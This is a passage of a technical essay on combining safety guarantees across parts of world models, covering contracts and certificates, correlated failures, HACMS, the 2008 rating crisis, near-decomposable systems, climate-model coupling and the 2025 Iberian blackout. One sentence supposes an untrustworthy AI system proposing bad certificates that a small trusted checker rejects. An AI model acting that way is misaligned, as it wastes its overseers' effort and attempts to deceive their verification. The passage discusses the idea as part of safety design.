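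Here $\alpha(a)$ limits how much an input $a$ can add, and $-\varphi$ is a standard rate of decay. The function $\lambda$ is the *slack*, the amount by which the decay can fall short of this rate. The remaining decay, $\varphi - \lambda(\varphi)$, must still increase from zero without limit as $\varphi$ does. The certificate also includes a guarantee $\gamma$ on the output, which may never exceed $\varphi$.

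For the machine $dx/dt = -x + a$, we can take $\varphi = x^2$. Since $2xa \le x^2 + a^2$,

$$\frac{d(x^2)}{dt} = -2x^2 + 2xa \;\le\; a^2 - x^2,$$

so the machine has a certificate with no slack at all.

Now let this kind of machine send its output $m$ to a second one, and suppose that both certificates have zero slack. Adding them gives

$$\frac{d(\varphi_1+\varphi_2)}{dt} \;\le\; \alpha_1(a) + \alpha_2(m) - (\varphi_1+\varphi_2).$$

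The outside world supplies only $a$. The term $\alpha_2(m)$ comes from inside the joined system, so the decay has to absorb it. The first machine's guarantee says that $\gamma_1(m) \le \varphi_1$. It is therefore enough to find an increasing function $\kappa$ with

$$\kappa(\gamma_1(m)) \;\ge\; \alpha_2(m) \quad \text{for every } m,$$

because then $\alpha_2(m) \le \kappa(\varphi_1) \le \kappa(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$. The joined system has a certificate with slack $\kappa$, provided that enough decay remains.

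The worked example in Capucci and Myers has $\alpha_1$ where this condition has $\alpha_2$, apparently because two indices were swapped. As printed, the condition compares the first machine's output with the assumption about its own input. A type check would catch the error whenever that machine's output and input have different types.

Suppose the second machine is $dy/dt = -y + cx$, so that $\alpha_2(m) = c^2m^2$ and the slack is $c^2$ times the combined Lyapunov function. At $c=0.5$, the connection uses a quarter of the decay and leaves three quarters. At $c=2$, it would need four times the available decay, so the check fails.

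Yet this chain is stable for every $c$, because $x$ decays to zero regardless of $y$, and $y$ then decays to zero too. An engineer can repair the proof by giving the first Lyapunov function more weight. With $5x^2 + y^2$, the connection cancels only four fifths of the decay. This weakens the guarantee, because outside disturbances now count five times as much in the certificate.

The feedback pair cannot be repaired this way. With the plain sum $x^2+y^2$, the two connections use a share $k^2$ of the decay, which leaves some decay only if $k<1$. Giving one machine more weight reduces the share that one connection uses and raises the share that the other uses by the same factor. The slack used by each connection adds up as modellers join more parts, so a large system can run out of slack even when each connection looks harmless.

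### From a simple model to a detailed one

Capucci and Myers's second rule carries a certificate from a simplified system to a detailed one. It needs a map $\sigma$ from detailed states $q$ to simple ones such that simplifying a state and then running the simple system gives the same result as running the detailed system and then simplifying. If $\varphi$ certifies the simple system, then $\varphi(\sigma(q))$ certifies the detailed one.

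For example, a detailed model of the waterworks might track both the water level and the chlorine concentration. If chlorine does not affect the level, a map from the detailed model to the simple tank can drop it. A proof that the simple tank never overflows then carries over to the detailed model, though it gives no information about the chlorine. The same map would not work for a stability certificate, because the chlorine could drift away from its proper value while the Lyapunov function stayed at zero.

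This rule would help auditors of a world model, who could check a small model and apply the result to a large one. But it requires an exact match, and useful simplifications are often inexact. For instance, the map that merges recovered people with susceptible ones is no longer exact once the epidemic models have rates, because the simple model then predicts more infections than the detailed one.

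Myers (2025) had already presented the idea of certifying both systems and their couplings in a talk, *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*. The 2026 paper also concentrates on the algebra, and leaves for future work the practical implementations that would use it to check actual models. It is not yet clear from the paper how much effort the method would save on a power grid.

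### The assumption nobody inside can discharge

When contracts combine, the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others, but the assumption $\alpha'$ about the outside world remains. Joining the waterworks to a model of the town may let modellers derive "households draw at most 10 cubic metres an hour" from assumptions about the town's population and weather, but somebody still has to justify those assumptions. If modellers keep adding parts until no outside inputs are left, the remaining assumptions become laws of the model.

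Strong assumptions also make contracts easy to prove. For example, a manufacturer could truthfully guarantee that a tank will never overflow as long as its pump stays off. A library of certified parts is useful only if its contracts assume conditions that users can meet.

In its revised thesis, ARIA wants people to check these assumptions, with software to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, it also wants monitors on the running system. At the waterworks, a flow meter on the pump would show 14 cubic metres an hour instead of the 10 assumed in the contract, and operators could respond before the tank overflowed.

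A monitor gives useful warning only if it measures the right variable and leaves enough time to act. It would miss influences that bypass the declared interface. Assumptions about what people will do are harder to check in advance, because a reliable system may change how they behave.

### Controllers learned in pieces

Machine learning can find certificates that nobody could write by hand. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained neural-network controllers for a task that they divided into stages. The controllers had to steer a point through nine rooms from one corner of a square to the opposite corner without touching certain walls, while random noise disturbed every move.

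Each stage is a *reach-avoid* problem, which requires the point to reach a target region and avoid an unsafe one. A second neural network represents a function $V$ that serves as the certificate. $V$ is at most 1 wherever the stage may begin and at least $L$ in the unsafe region. Until the point reaches its target, $V$ must also fall on average at each step, by at least a fixed factor $\rho < 1$. A quantity that starts at 1 and tends to fall is unlikely to climb to $L$. Žikelić and colleagues prove that

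$$P(\text{target reached safely}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\rho^N}{L},$$

where $N$ is a lower limit on the number of steps needed to reach the unsafe region. The earlier bound was $1 - 1/L$. In an example based on the nine rooms, with $L = 100$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the new term raises the guaranteed probability from 99 per cent to about 99.87 per cent.

The stages can be combined because each controller's guarantee holds from every starting point in its region, and the target region of one stage is the starting region of the next. The second controller's guarantee therefore holds however the first one reached that region, and the probabilities guaranteed for each stage can be multiplied.

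In the experiment, an earlier method that treated the whole task at once found no controller with a guarantee. The method of Žikelić and colleagues found a three-stage route with guaranteed success probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent for the stages, which gave a guarantee of 33.0 per cent for the whole route. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, failed verification. None of the plotted runs along the certified route entered an unsafe area, so the true probability of success may be much higher. The method's bounds aren't guaranteed to be tight, and it may return no controller at all.

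A guarantee of 33 per cent is far too low for any safety-critical use, but it is more than the undivided method achieved. Because the guarantees for the stages are multiplied together, longer tasks need a stronger guarantee at each stage. To guarantee 90 per cent over ten stages, each stage needs about 99 per cent. The stages happen one after another, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when several controllers running at the same time disturb each other.

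Later work has extended such certificates to claims about whole histories. Capucci and Myers cite papers from 2024 and 2025 by Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, and by a group that includes Žikelić and Thomas Henzinger. These methods couple the system to an automaton that recognises the desired histories, then look for a Lyapunov-like function on the pair. Capucci and Myers believe their own theory can extend to these certificates, which would let engineers combine them part by part.

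ARIA wants its software to store neural certificates alongside the models they certify. Certificates are attractive because AI systems can do the hard work of finding them, while a small, trusted program checks them. An untrustworthy AI system could waste time by proposing bad certificates, but it could not get one accepted unless the checker had a fault.

### HACMS

The best evidence that guarantees can combine in working machines comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the DARPA programme that Ammann cites. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots.

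At the start of the programme, professional penetration testers, called the Red Team, had six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. Researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, and the Red Team tested the vehicles again after each one.

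In the first phase, researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They built a formal model of how the components fitted together and attached assume-guarantee contracts to it. A tool called AGREE used these contracts to verify properties of the whole system. The researchers proved that the software was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated. They also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually affect the motor controller. The Red Team had six weeks and full access to the code and design documents, but could not break in.

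The second phase tested whether verified software could run safely beside unverified software. Researchers used the verified kernel seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux with a camera application. Boeing set up its helicopter in a similar way. This time the Red Team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. It destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

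This strong result depends on a contract in which each part makes only weak assumptions about its neighbours, which isolation makes possible. The flight software's safety did not depend on how the Linux partition behaved, because seL4 prevented that partition from interfering. Parts that cannot affect each other also do not need to satisfy a small-gain condition. Isolation gives less protection when one part has to use another's output. If the flight software had steered by the camera's pictures, an attacker could have misled it with false ones without leaving the Linux partition.

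In the third phase, researchers added a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave that area. The monitor protects this one property without requiring the rest of the software to be correct.

All these results rest on assumptions. The programme considered only remote attackers and assumed that the hardware was correct. The proof about messages covers only those that arrive, because an attacker can jam the radio. Six weeks of failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, but they test whether the proof's assumptions fit the real vehicle, which a proof cannot do. Fisher and colleagues are partly describing their own agency's programme, so an independent account would be useful.

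The errors that remain in a verified program are likely to be in the parts its proof assumes are correct. CompCert, another verified program, is a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Its designers proved that its output is equivalent to the source. In 2011 John Regehr's group reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, whose bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. The group used six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in CompCert's verified middle section, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding section.

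The effort of proof limits how far engineers can extend this approach. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. CompCert took only three person-years, including its proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is because it is easier to state what a compiler should do, and because a compiler consists of separate passes, each with its own proof, while the functions of a microkernel are closely entangled. If they are right about the second reason, modular structure saves a great deal of work, but only in systems that are actually modular. ARIA acknowledges that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, and is betting that AI will change this.

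HACMS engineers could also choose the structure of what they verified. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. They also recommend dividing a system so that only the critical code needs a proof. Neither recommendation helps much in modelling a river basin or an epidemic, where the parts and their connections already exist and nobody can redesign them to make the proof easier.

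## Combining parts whose behaviour is uncertain

ARIA wants an upper limit on the probability of harm, so a modeller who combines guarantees will often have to combine probabilities. Žikelić and colleagues could multiply the success probabilities of their stages because each stage's guarantee held regardless of how the previous stage ended. When parts run side by side, multiplying is correct only if they fail independently, which can't be determined from their separate probabilities.

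### Two pumps

Suppose the waterworks buys a second pump as a standby. On any given day each pump fails with probability 0.01, and the town loses its water only if both fail. Let $p$ be the probability that both fail. The first pump then fails alone with probability $0.01 - p$, and so does the second, which leaves $0.98 + p$ for days when both work. None of these four probabilities can be negative, so

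$$0 \le p \le 0.01.$$

Both extremes are possible. If the pumps fail only when a crew takes them out of service, and the crew never takes out both on the same day, $p$ is 0. If they fail only during power cuts, and both use the same supply, $p$ is 0.01. If they fail independently, $p$ is 0.0001, and the town would lose its water about once in 27 years, compared with three or four times a year when $p$ is 0.01.

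For two parts that fail with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the same argument gives the general limits, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

To narrow this range, engineers have to observe the pumps together or find out what they share. Testing each pump separately for longer would make the figure of 0.01 more precise but would not narrow the range.

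### Independence by default

Modelling software needs a rule for placing random parts side by side, and the standard rule assumes that the parts are independent. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) describes the usual mathematical setting, in which each process is a table that gives the probability of every output for every input. Placing two processes side by side multiplies each entry of one table by each entry of the other. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01, this gives 0.0001 for both failing, 0.0099 for each failing alone and 0.9801 for neither failing. Moore machines with random updates combine in the same way.

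A modeller who knows of a shared cause therefore has to include it as a separate part. Suppose the power supply fails on a given day with probability 0.005 and stops both pumps, and on other days each pump fails independently with a probability of about 0.005. Each pump still fails on one day in a hundred, but both fail with probability 0.00503, about 50 times what it would be if their failures were independent. In the wiring diagram, the supply's output has to split and go to both pumps. Giving each pump its own supply with the same failure rate would make the failures independent again.

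If the modeller leaves the supply out, no type check will reveal the omission, and each pump will still have the correct failure rate.

### Chance and ignorance

Liell-Cock and Staton explain two sorts of uncertainty with two urns. The first contains one ball marked "true" and one marked "false", so a draw is "true" with probability 0.5. The second contains an unknown number of balls in an unknown ratio, and we know only that it isn't empty. They call a draw from the second urn Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about this kind of uncertainty in 1921.

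Assigning a probability of 0.5 to the second urn as well can produce false confidence. Suppose there are ten such urns and harm occurs only if all ten draws are "true". Treating each draw as a fair coin toss gives a probability of 1 in 1,024. But every urn might contain only "true" balls, in which case harm is certain.

*Imprecise probability* represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions. For the first urn, the set contains only the distribution that gives "true" a probability of 0.5. For the second, it contains a distribution for every probability of "true" from 0 to 1. For the two pumps, it contains one distribution for each value of $p$ from 0 to 0.01. The class of models $\mathcal{M}$ in ARIA's guarantee is such a set. A modeller can also use one to represent the choices of people whose behaviour nobody can predict.

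### Why the order of steps causes trouble

Combining chance with ignorance is harder than handling either alone. Suppose someone set the thermostat in a pump house for either summer or winter, and nobody knows which. Tomorrow will be hot or cold with probability 0.5 each. The pump fails on a hot day if the thermostat is set for winter, and on a cold day if it is set for summer. The probability that the pump fails is therefore exactly 0.5 under either thermostat setting.

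The weather and the setting do not affect each other, so the order in which the model determines them should not matter. If it determines the weather first, the description becomes "if it is hot, look up a setting and see whether the pump fails; if it is cold, look up a setting and see whether the pump fails." The same description fits a pump house with one thermostat for hot days and another for cold days. With two thermostats, the probability of failure is 0 if both settings are right, 0.5 if only one is wrong, and 1 if both are wrong. The usual rules for rewriting programs would therefore let us wrongly prove that the two pump houses are equivalent.

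Liell-Cock and Staton derive this contradiction line by line for a similar pair of programs. They also give a short algebraic version, already known from earlier work. Write $t + u$ for a choice between $t$ and $u$ by a fair coin, and $t \oplus u$ for a choice by an unknown urn. Assume that choosing between two copies of the same thing changes nothing, that swapping the two options changes nothing, and that independent choices can happen in either order. Then

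$$t \oplus u = (t \oplus u) + (t \oplus u) = (t \oplus u) + (u \oplus t) = (t+u) \oplus (u+t) = (t+u) \oplus (t+u) = t+u.$$

Not knowing which of two outcomes will occur has become a 50% chance of each. The leading earlier approach, which works directly with sets of distributions, avoids this by giving up the rule that the order in which unconnected parts act doesn't matter. But wiring diagrams need that rule, because a drawing of two unconnected parts doesn't show which one acts first.

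### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton keep the rule about order and give every unknown choice a name. In the pump house with one thermostat, both branches of the description refer to the setting $a_1$. With two thermostats, one branch refers to $a_1$ and the other to $a_2$, so rewriting can no longer confuse them. If $A$ is the set of names, a model with outcomes $X$ becomes a function

$$2^A \to D(X),$$

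which assigns a probability distribution over the outcomes to each way of settling the named choices. For one thermostat, both settings lead to a failure probability of 0.5. Swapping the two options of a choice now requires relabelling its name, which blocks the algebraic argument.

When modellers join two parts, the theory keeps each part's unknowns separate, even if two teams both named an unknown $a_1$. If both teams are uncertain about the same fact, such as the quality of a batch of steel, they have to model that fact as a shared part and pass its value to both models, as with the power supply.

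Forgetting the names loosens the bounds. An analyst who works with sets alone would record that the pump's failure probability is anywhere from 0 to 1 on both hot and cold days. Combining these records gives 0 to 1 for tomorrow, although the true answer for one thermostat is 0.5. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that keeping the names always gives bounds at least as tight as combining the sets, and sometimes tighter. Forgetting the names is at least a safe error because it only makes the sets too large, whereas the composed reachability relations of Baez and Master's nets could omit a dangerous route.

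They also prove that treating any more descriptions as equal would break the theory's rules or conflate different sets of distributions. So a better theory of the same kind could not remove the names.

The theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and a fixed number of unknowns, so it cannot yet model a pump house that meets a new unknown every day indefinitely. How to learn from data in such a language is also an open question. Staton presented the idea at the Birmingham meeting. Dalrymple, in his report on the meeting, called imprecise probabilities of reaching a given state the most critical feature for the programme to model. He also recorded doubts about how to implement the names and whether they would help in practice.

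### Joining can sharpen what is known

Willems, in *Open Stochastic Systems* (2013), reached the distinction between chance and ignorance starting from physics. A warm resistor generates a small random voltage $\varepsilon$, so a 100-ohm resistor obeys $V = 100I + \varepsilon$. This law gives the probability that $V - 100I$ lies between, say, −0.3 and 0.3 volts, but no probability for $V$ alone, because $V also depends on what the resistor is connected to. Willems therefore requires a stochastic model to specify which statements have a probability, as well as what those probabilities are.

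Now connect the resistor to the 12-volt source with an internal resistance of 50 ohms, which has its own noise $\varepsilon'$ and obeys $V = 12 - 50I + \varepsilon'$. Solving the two equations gives

$$V = 8 + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon', \qquad I = 0.08 + \frac{\varepsilon' - \varepsilon}{150}.$$

Both variables now have probability distributions. If the two noises are independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 volts (far more than real thermal noise), $V$ is normally distributed around 8 volts with a standard deviation of 0.22 volts. The probability of a voltage above 8.22 is then about 16 per cent, which we can calculate from the joined system but not from either part alone.

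Uncertain parts can be combined only if they are what Willems calls *complementary*, meaning that their probabilities can apply to the same variables without conflict. A model that already assigns a probability to every statement about its variables describes a closed system, which can be combined with hardly any other. Suppose an epidemiologist and a grid engineer each supply a complete probability distribution for the number of people at home. Their models cannot simply share that variable, because each already fixes its distribution. At least one model has to leave that distribution unspecified and describe only how other quantities depend on the number of people at home.

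Willems's rule for joining two systems also assumes that they are independent. If a nearby motor disturbs both devices in exactly the same way, the standard deviation of $V$ rises from 0.22 to 0.3 volts. If it disturbs them in opposite ways, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 volts. Willems allows for such cases, but the modeller then has to start from a joint model of both devices, and the separate models don't contain enough information to build one.

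Inferring the parts from the whole is harder still. Willems proves, for linear systems with normally distributed noise, that measurements of a joined system do not determine the laws of its parts. For the circuit, voltages and currents recorded while the source is attached fit many different resistors, each paired with a suitable source. He points out that sales figures from a market in equilibrium are likewise not enough to determine how demand responds to price. An engineer can test the resistor separately, but an economist usually needs other evidence about the market's supply side.

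*A Categorical Treatment of Open Linear Systems* has since expressed Willems's idea in category theory, using distributions that combine normally distributed noise with complete lack of information.

### What the rating agencies assumed

The 2008 financial crisis is a measured case of assumptions about dependence failing. Banks had pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. These mortgage-backed securities came in layers called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche took the first losses, and those in the top tranche, usually rated AAA, the best rating, lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted.

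In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) compared the three-year default probabilities in the rating agency Standard & Poor's software in June 2006 with the shares of American subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009. Subprime securities are backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit records.

| Rating | Assumed default probability | Actual default rate |
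|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA securities defaulted about 12 times as often as the software assumed, and the A securities about 330 times as often. Lenders had lowered their standards and unemployment rose sharply, but dependence between the loans was also a cause. The pools were supposed to be safe partly because they contained loans from many regions, but the fall in house prices led to defaults across regions.

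The role of dependence is clearer in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Banks created these by buying tranches of mortgage-backed securities, often rated only BBB, and pooling them again. Most of a CDO's value could then receive a AAA rating. MacKenzie compares the reasoning to tossing coins. Twenty independent coins all land tails about once in a million tries, but if every coin lands the same way as the first, they all land tails half the time.

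Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, and Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said Standard & Poor's took its figure from corporate debt because these securities had defaulted too rarely to give a reliable estimate. Another said a figure of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from the BBB tranches unprofitable. Around 2006, specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because they considered their method simplistic and were not responsible for rating these CDOs. More than 80 per cent of these CDOs from 2007 later recorded an event of default, which is formally triggered when a CDO's assets perform very poorly.

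The agencies had divided the work much as a team building a composable world model might. One group rated the mortgage-backed securities, another rated the CDOs, and the interface between them was the rating. A rating describes how likely a security is to default, but not which other securities will default with it. Both groups therefore counted diversification as reducing risk, although the first pooling had already removed most of the risk that diversification can remove. When a CDO contained other CDOs based on corporate debt, a single group rated both levels. It merged the underlying debts, so it could see when the same company appeared more than once.

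The top ratings held up better than the number of downgrades suggests. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches of structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. But downgraded securities do not necessarily default, and commentary from AIER, an American free-market research institute, puts losses on AAA subprime securities at only 0.42 per cent. In MacKenzie's figures, the ratings were most wrong for the tranches just below the top, which formed much of the raw material for the CDOs.

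### The cost of assuming nothing

The agencies could have avoided guessing a correlation by allowing for every possible dependence. Suppose a tranche defaults if at least half the securities in its pool do, and each security defaults with probability $q$. On average a share $q$ of the pool defaults, so the probability that half or more of it defaults is at most $2q$. With the assumed BBB figure of 0.488 per cent, this limit is 0.976 per cent, which is too high to justify a AAA rating. The limit would still have been far too low, because the figure for each security was wrong. The same rule would also show no benefit from pooling fire insurance on houses in different cities, even though those risks are nearly independent.

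When the failure of any one part causes harm, allowing for every possible dependence between parts raises the estimated probability of harm only slightly. If a system has 100 parts that each fail with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is about 0.095 under independence and at most 0.1 under any dependence. The increase is much larger for backups. A third pump would reduce the probability of losing the town's water from 0.0001 to 0.000001 under independence, but the upper limit under unknown dependence would stay at 0.01, however many pumps the waterworks added.

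If the town accepts a risk of 0.001 per day, the range from 0 to 0.01 for the probability that both pumps fail is sound but too wide to show whether they are safe enough. Evidence about the power supply might narrow it enough. If the supply fails with a probability of at most 0.0005 and the pumps otherwise fail independently, the probability that both fail is at most 0.0006. But the engineers then have to rule out other shared causes, such as a faulty batch of bearings in both pumps.

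## How far the physical world separates into parts

An engineer can look for everything two pumps share, such as a power supply or a batch of bearings, but a world model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, too many for anyone to investigate. Building such a model from parts is practical only if most things affect most others so little that modellers can ignore the effect or summarise it in a few numbers. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called this the "empty world hypothesis" and argued that nature largely fits it.

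### Where parts come from

Herbert Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why parts exist. Each builds watches from 1,000 pieces and has to put down his work whenever the telephone rings. One of them, Tempus, makes watches that fall apart if he puts them down unfinished. The other, Hora, builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he has to redo only a few pieces after an interruption. Simon estimated that if there is a 1 per cent chance of a call with each piece added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports the argument just as well.

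The same arithmetic applies to things that form by chance. Complex things appear much sooner if they can form from smaller ones that are already stable. Simon therefore concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve".

He also argued that links between parts are weak because strong bonds get used up within the parts. The atoms in a water molecule use up their capacity for strong bonds on each other, which leaves only weaker attractions between molecules. A typical bond inside a molecule has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel in large bodies, so gravity dominates among planets and stars.

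The parable explains why complex things contain units that can survive alone, but it doesn't show that the units stay independent after assembly. Hora's units are stable on the bench, but in a running watch the gears turn one another. Simon himself also raised the possibility that the world may look hierarchical partly because systems without this structure are too complicated for us to notice or understand.

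### Fast inside, slow between

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach about the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

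Simon and the economist Albert Ando had proved a general theorem about such systems in 1961. A chain of four states shows how it works. States 1 and 2 form one block, and states 3 and 4 form another. At each step, the system stays where it is with probability 0.59, switches to the other state in its block with probability 0.40, and crosses to the corresponding state in the other block with probability 0.01:

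$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.59 & 0.40 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0.40 & 0.59 & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & 0.59 & 0.40 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 0.40 & 0.59 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which one pattern of differences shrinks at every step. The eigenvalues are $0.59 \pm 0.40 \pm 0.01$, which gives 1, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.18. The first reflects the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. The others belong to these differences:

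| Difference | Eigenvalue | Left after 3 steps | Left after 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two blocks | 0.98 | 94% | 49% |
| Inside the blocks, in the same direction in both | 0.20 | 0.8% | almost nothing |
| Inside the blocks, in opposite directions | 0.18 | 0.6% | almost nothing |

If the system starts in state 1, the probabilities of the four states after three steps are 0.489, 0.482, 0.015 and 0.014. By then, which state of the first block the system started in has little effect on these probabilities, but which block it started in still affects them after dozens of steps.

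A modeller can therefore replace the four states with one variable, the probability $b$ of being in the first block:

$$b_{n+1} = 0.99\,b_n + 0.01\,(1-b_n).$$

In this chain the equation is exact from the first step, because every state has the same chance of crossing. Simon and Ando's theorem is needed when that chance differs between states. Suppose the system can cross to the other block only from states 1 and 3, with probability 0.02 at each step. The chance of crossing at the next step is 0.02 from state 1 and zero from state 2, so the equation for $b$ is wrong at first. Within a few steps, the system is about equally likely to be in either state of its block, and the chance of crossing settles near 0.01. The theorem guarantees this, to any accuracy we like, for linear systems whose blocks each settle down on their own, provided that the links between blocks are weak enough. Each block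 first settles as if it were alone, and then the proportions inside it stay nearly fixed while the totals slowly shift.

This allows two simplifications. Over a few steps, a modeller can study one block and ignore the other, because the chance of being in the other block after five steps is only about 5 per cent. Over longer spans, one variable per block is enough, so a chain of 1,000 states in ten blocks needs ten variables.

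Both simplifications fail if the links are strong. With probabilities of 0.21 for switching inside the block and 0.20 for crossing, the eigenvalues below 1 are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.18. Differences between the blocks vanish about as fast as some of those inside them, so there is no span of time over which the blocks behave as units. Even when the links are weak, the summary is useless for some safety questions. If a pump overheats whenever the system enters state 2, a modeller who records only the block can't tell whether the pump has overheated.

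The theorem also assumes that the links between parts keep the same strength. Weak interaction now does not prove that the interaction will stay weak. Simon's rooms, for example, are nearly independent while the doors are shut, but a fire could burn through the walls.

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he considered them common in nature. He supported this with examples from chemistry, physics and organisations, but did not try to count them. To find out whether a particular system separates into usable parts, someone has to build the parts and join them.

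### Joining an ocean to an atmosphere

Climate modellers have been joining separate models of the atmosphere and the ocean for decades. The two seem well suited to separate modelling because weather patterns change within days and the deep ocean over centuries, and they exchange heat, water and momentum only at the surface where they meet. Separate groups of specialists built the models and tested them by supplying atmosphere models with observed sea-surface temperatures and holding conditions at the surface of ocean models close to observations. Many models passed these tests, but when modellers joined them in the 1980s, the simulated climate often drifted away from the real one.

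Testing the parts separately had hidden errors in what passed between them. Suppose an atmosphere model sends 10 watts too much heat into every square metre of sea. While the modeller prescribes the sea's temperature, the error has no effect, because the sea can't warm up. Once the modeller connects the atmosphere to an ocean model whose top 50 metres mix freely, the error warms that layer by about 1.5°C a year until the warmer water starts losing more heat.

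Modellers responded with *flux adjustments*. They calculated in advance the difference between the heat and fresh water coming from the atmosphere model and the amounts that would keep the ocean model realistic, then added that difference at each place and season while the joined model ran. In some places the heat adjustments came to tens of watts per square metre, and occasionally to about 100, whereas doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by about 4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates their size, because adjustments in different regions partly cancelled. But modellers had calculated the adjustments for the present climate, and nobody could show that they would still be right in a warmer one.

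In the late 1990s, several groups built coupled models that did not need flux adjustments. HadCM3, from Britain's Hadley Centre, had a finer ocean grid than its predecessor, with cells 1.25 degrees wide. Its ocean moved heat more realistically, and its atmosphere supplied heat in amounts that the ocean could carry away. In a run of more than 400 simulated years that started from observed conditions, its average sea-surface temperature changed by less than 0.01°C per century. American modellers achieved similar stability partly by improving how their ocean model represented the mixing of heat by eddies too small for its grid. By 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its fourth assessment, most coupled models no longer used flux adjustments.

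This is good evidence that parts of the physical world can be modelled separately and then joined, but the parts became good enough only after joining them exposed their errors. A type check would have missed the errors in the early models, because both sides of the interface used watts per square metre. Modellers still adjust uncertain settings to balance the joined model's energy budget, and a stable average can hide regional errors of several degrees.

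### The Iberian blackout

An electricity grid is a harder test because its parts affect one another within a fraction of a second, and some can change which parts are connected. Protective devices disconnect a generator or a line when they measure a dangerous voltage, which saves the equipment but changes the grid for everything still on it.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's shared grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltages rose.

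The cascade involved *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Spanish rules required renewable generators to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50, however high the voltage was.

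In the half hour before the collapse, operators noticed power swinging back and forth across the grid. They connected more lines, reduced Spain's exports to France and set a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed output. The swings died out, but the lines now carried less power, which raised the voltage. During the swings, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low. They had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected.

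Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) fills in the minute before the first large disconnection. The rest of the sequence took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts; smaller ones lose another 208 |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada that carries 355 megawatts |
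| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, disconnects |

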